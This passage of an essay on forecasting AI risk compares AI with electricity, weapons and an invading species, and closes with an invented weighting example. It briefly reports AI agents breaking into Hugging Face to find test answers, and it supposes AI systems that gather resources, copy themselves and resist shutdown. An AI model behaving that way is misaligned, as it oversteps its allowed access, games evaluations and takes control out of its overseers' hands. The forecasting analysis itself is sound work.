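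On balance, the warning prevented many failures, but the predictions of social collapse were probably exaggerated. Most errors would have stopped or disrupted a single system, which staff could have repaired or worked around for a few days. The case is some evidence that not every fault in a connected system spreads. It is less useful for predicting AI accidents, because engineers knew what caused the fault and the exact date by which they had to fix it.

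### Electricity, weapons or a new species

People who disagree about AI often disagree about which past cases it resembles. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity. Garfinkel (2023) thinks history gives us reason to expect gradual change from a general-purpose technology, but that AI could be revolutionary if it replaced human labour in most fields. The closest comparisons would then be the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

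Economists who study growth have not agreed on how to classify AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast general-purpose technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everyone who wants them has them. Both comparisons concern economic output, so neither is much help in judging how dangerous AI might be.

Comparing AI with weapons draws attention to rival governments and malicious users. This comparison is compatible with comparing AI to electricity, because a technology can be useful throughout the economy and also make war deadlier. Iron, for example, was used for both ploughs and swords. A forecaster could use the history of electricity to estimate how fast hospitals will adopt AI, and the history of weapons to estimate how armies will use it.

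The comparison with a new species leads to the highest estimates of risk. In the 2023 forecasting experiment, the participants who were most worried about AI started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Many of those mammals died out, as did the Neanderthals, though scientists still debate how much of this humans caused. Other new species have generally done less harm. A rule of thumb in ecology, the "tens rule", holds that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, though later studies found much higher rates for some groups of animals. The worried participants could fairly reply that a typical introduced species is not more intelligent than the animals already there, but this leaves humans as almost the only relevant case. Unlike AI systems, humans also had no designers who could inspect or retrain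 them.

The comparison with electricity would be stronger if AI's effects continued to depend on people deciding to install it and reorganise their work around it. The comparison with weapons would be stronger if a few users caused most of the damage and the damage rose sharply whenever a capable model became free to download.

The strongest evidence for comparing AI to a species would be AI systems that acquired resources, copied themselves and resisted shutdown without being told to, and kept doing so despite their developers' efforts to stop them. The Hugging Face break-in is only a partial example, because OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to a test that people had set them. An agent that broke in to keep itself running would be much stronger evidence.

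A forecaster can combine several reference classes by giving each a weight. As an invented example, suppose electricity gets a weight of 70 per cent, weapons 20 per cent and a new species 10 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe in each class is 0.1, 2 and 30 per cent respectively. The combined risk is about 3.5 per cent, of which the species comparison contributes 3 points. Moving half of the species weight to electricity would lower the total to about 2 per cent, but cutting electricity's risk to zero would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. Evidence about whether AI systems pursue aims of their own is therefore far more useful to this forecaster than another study of how factories adopted electric motors.
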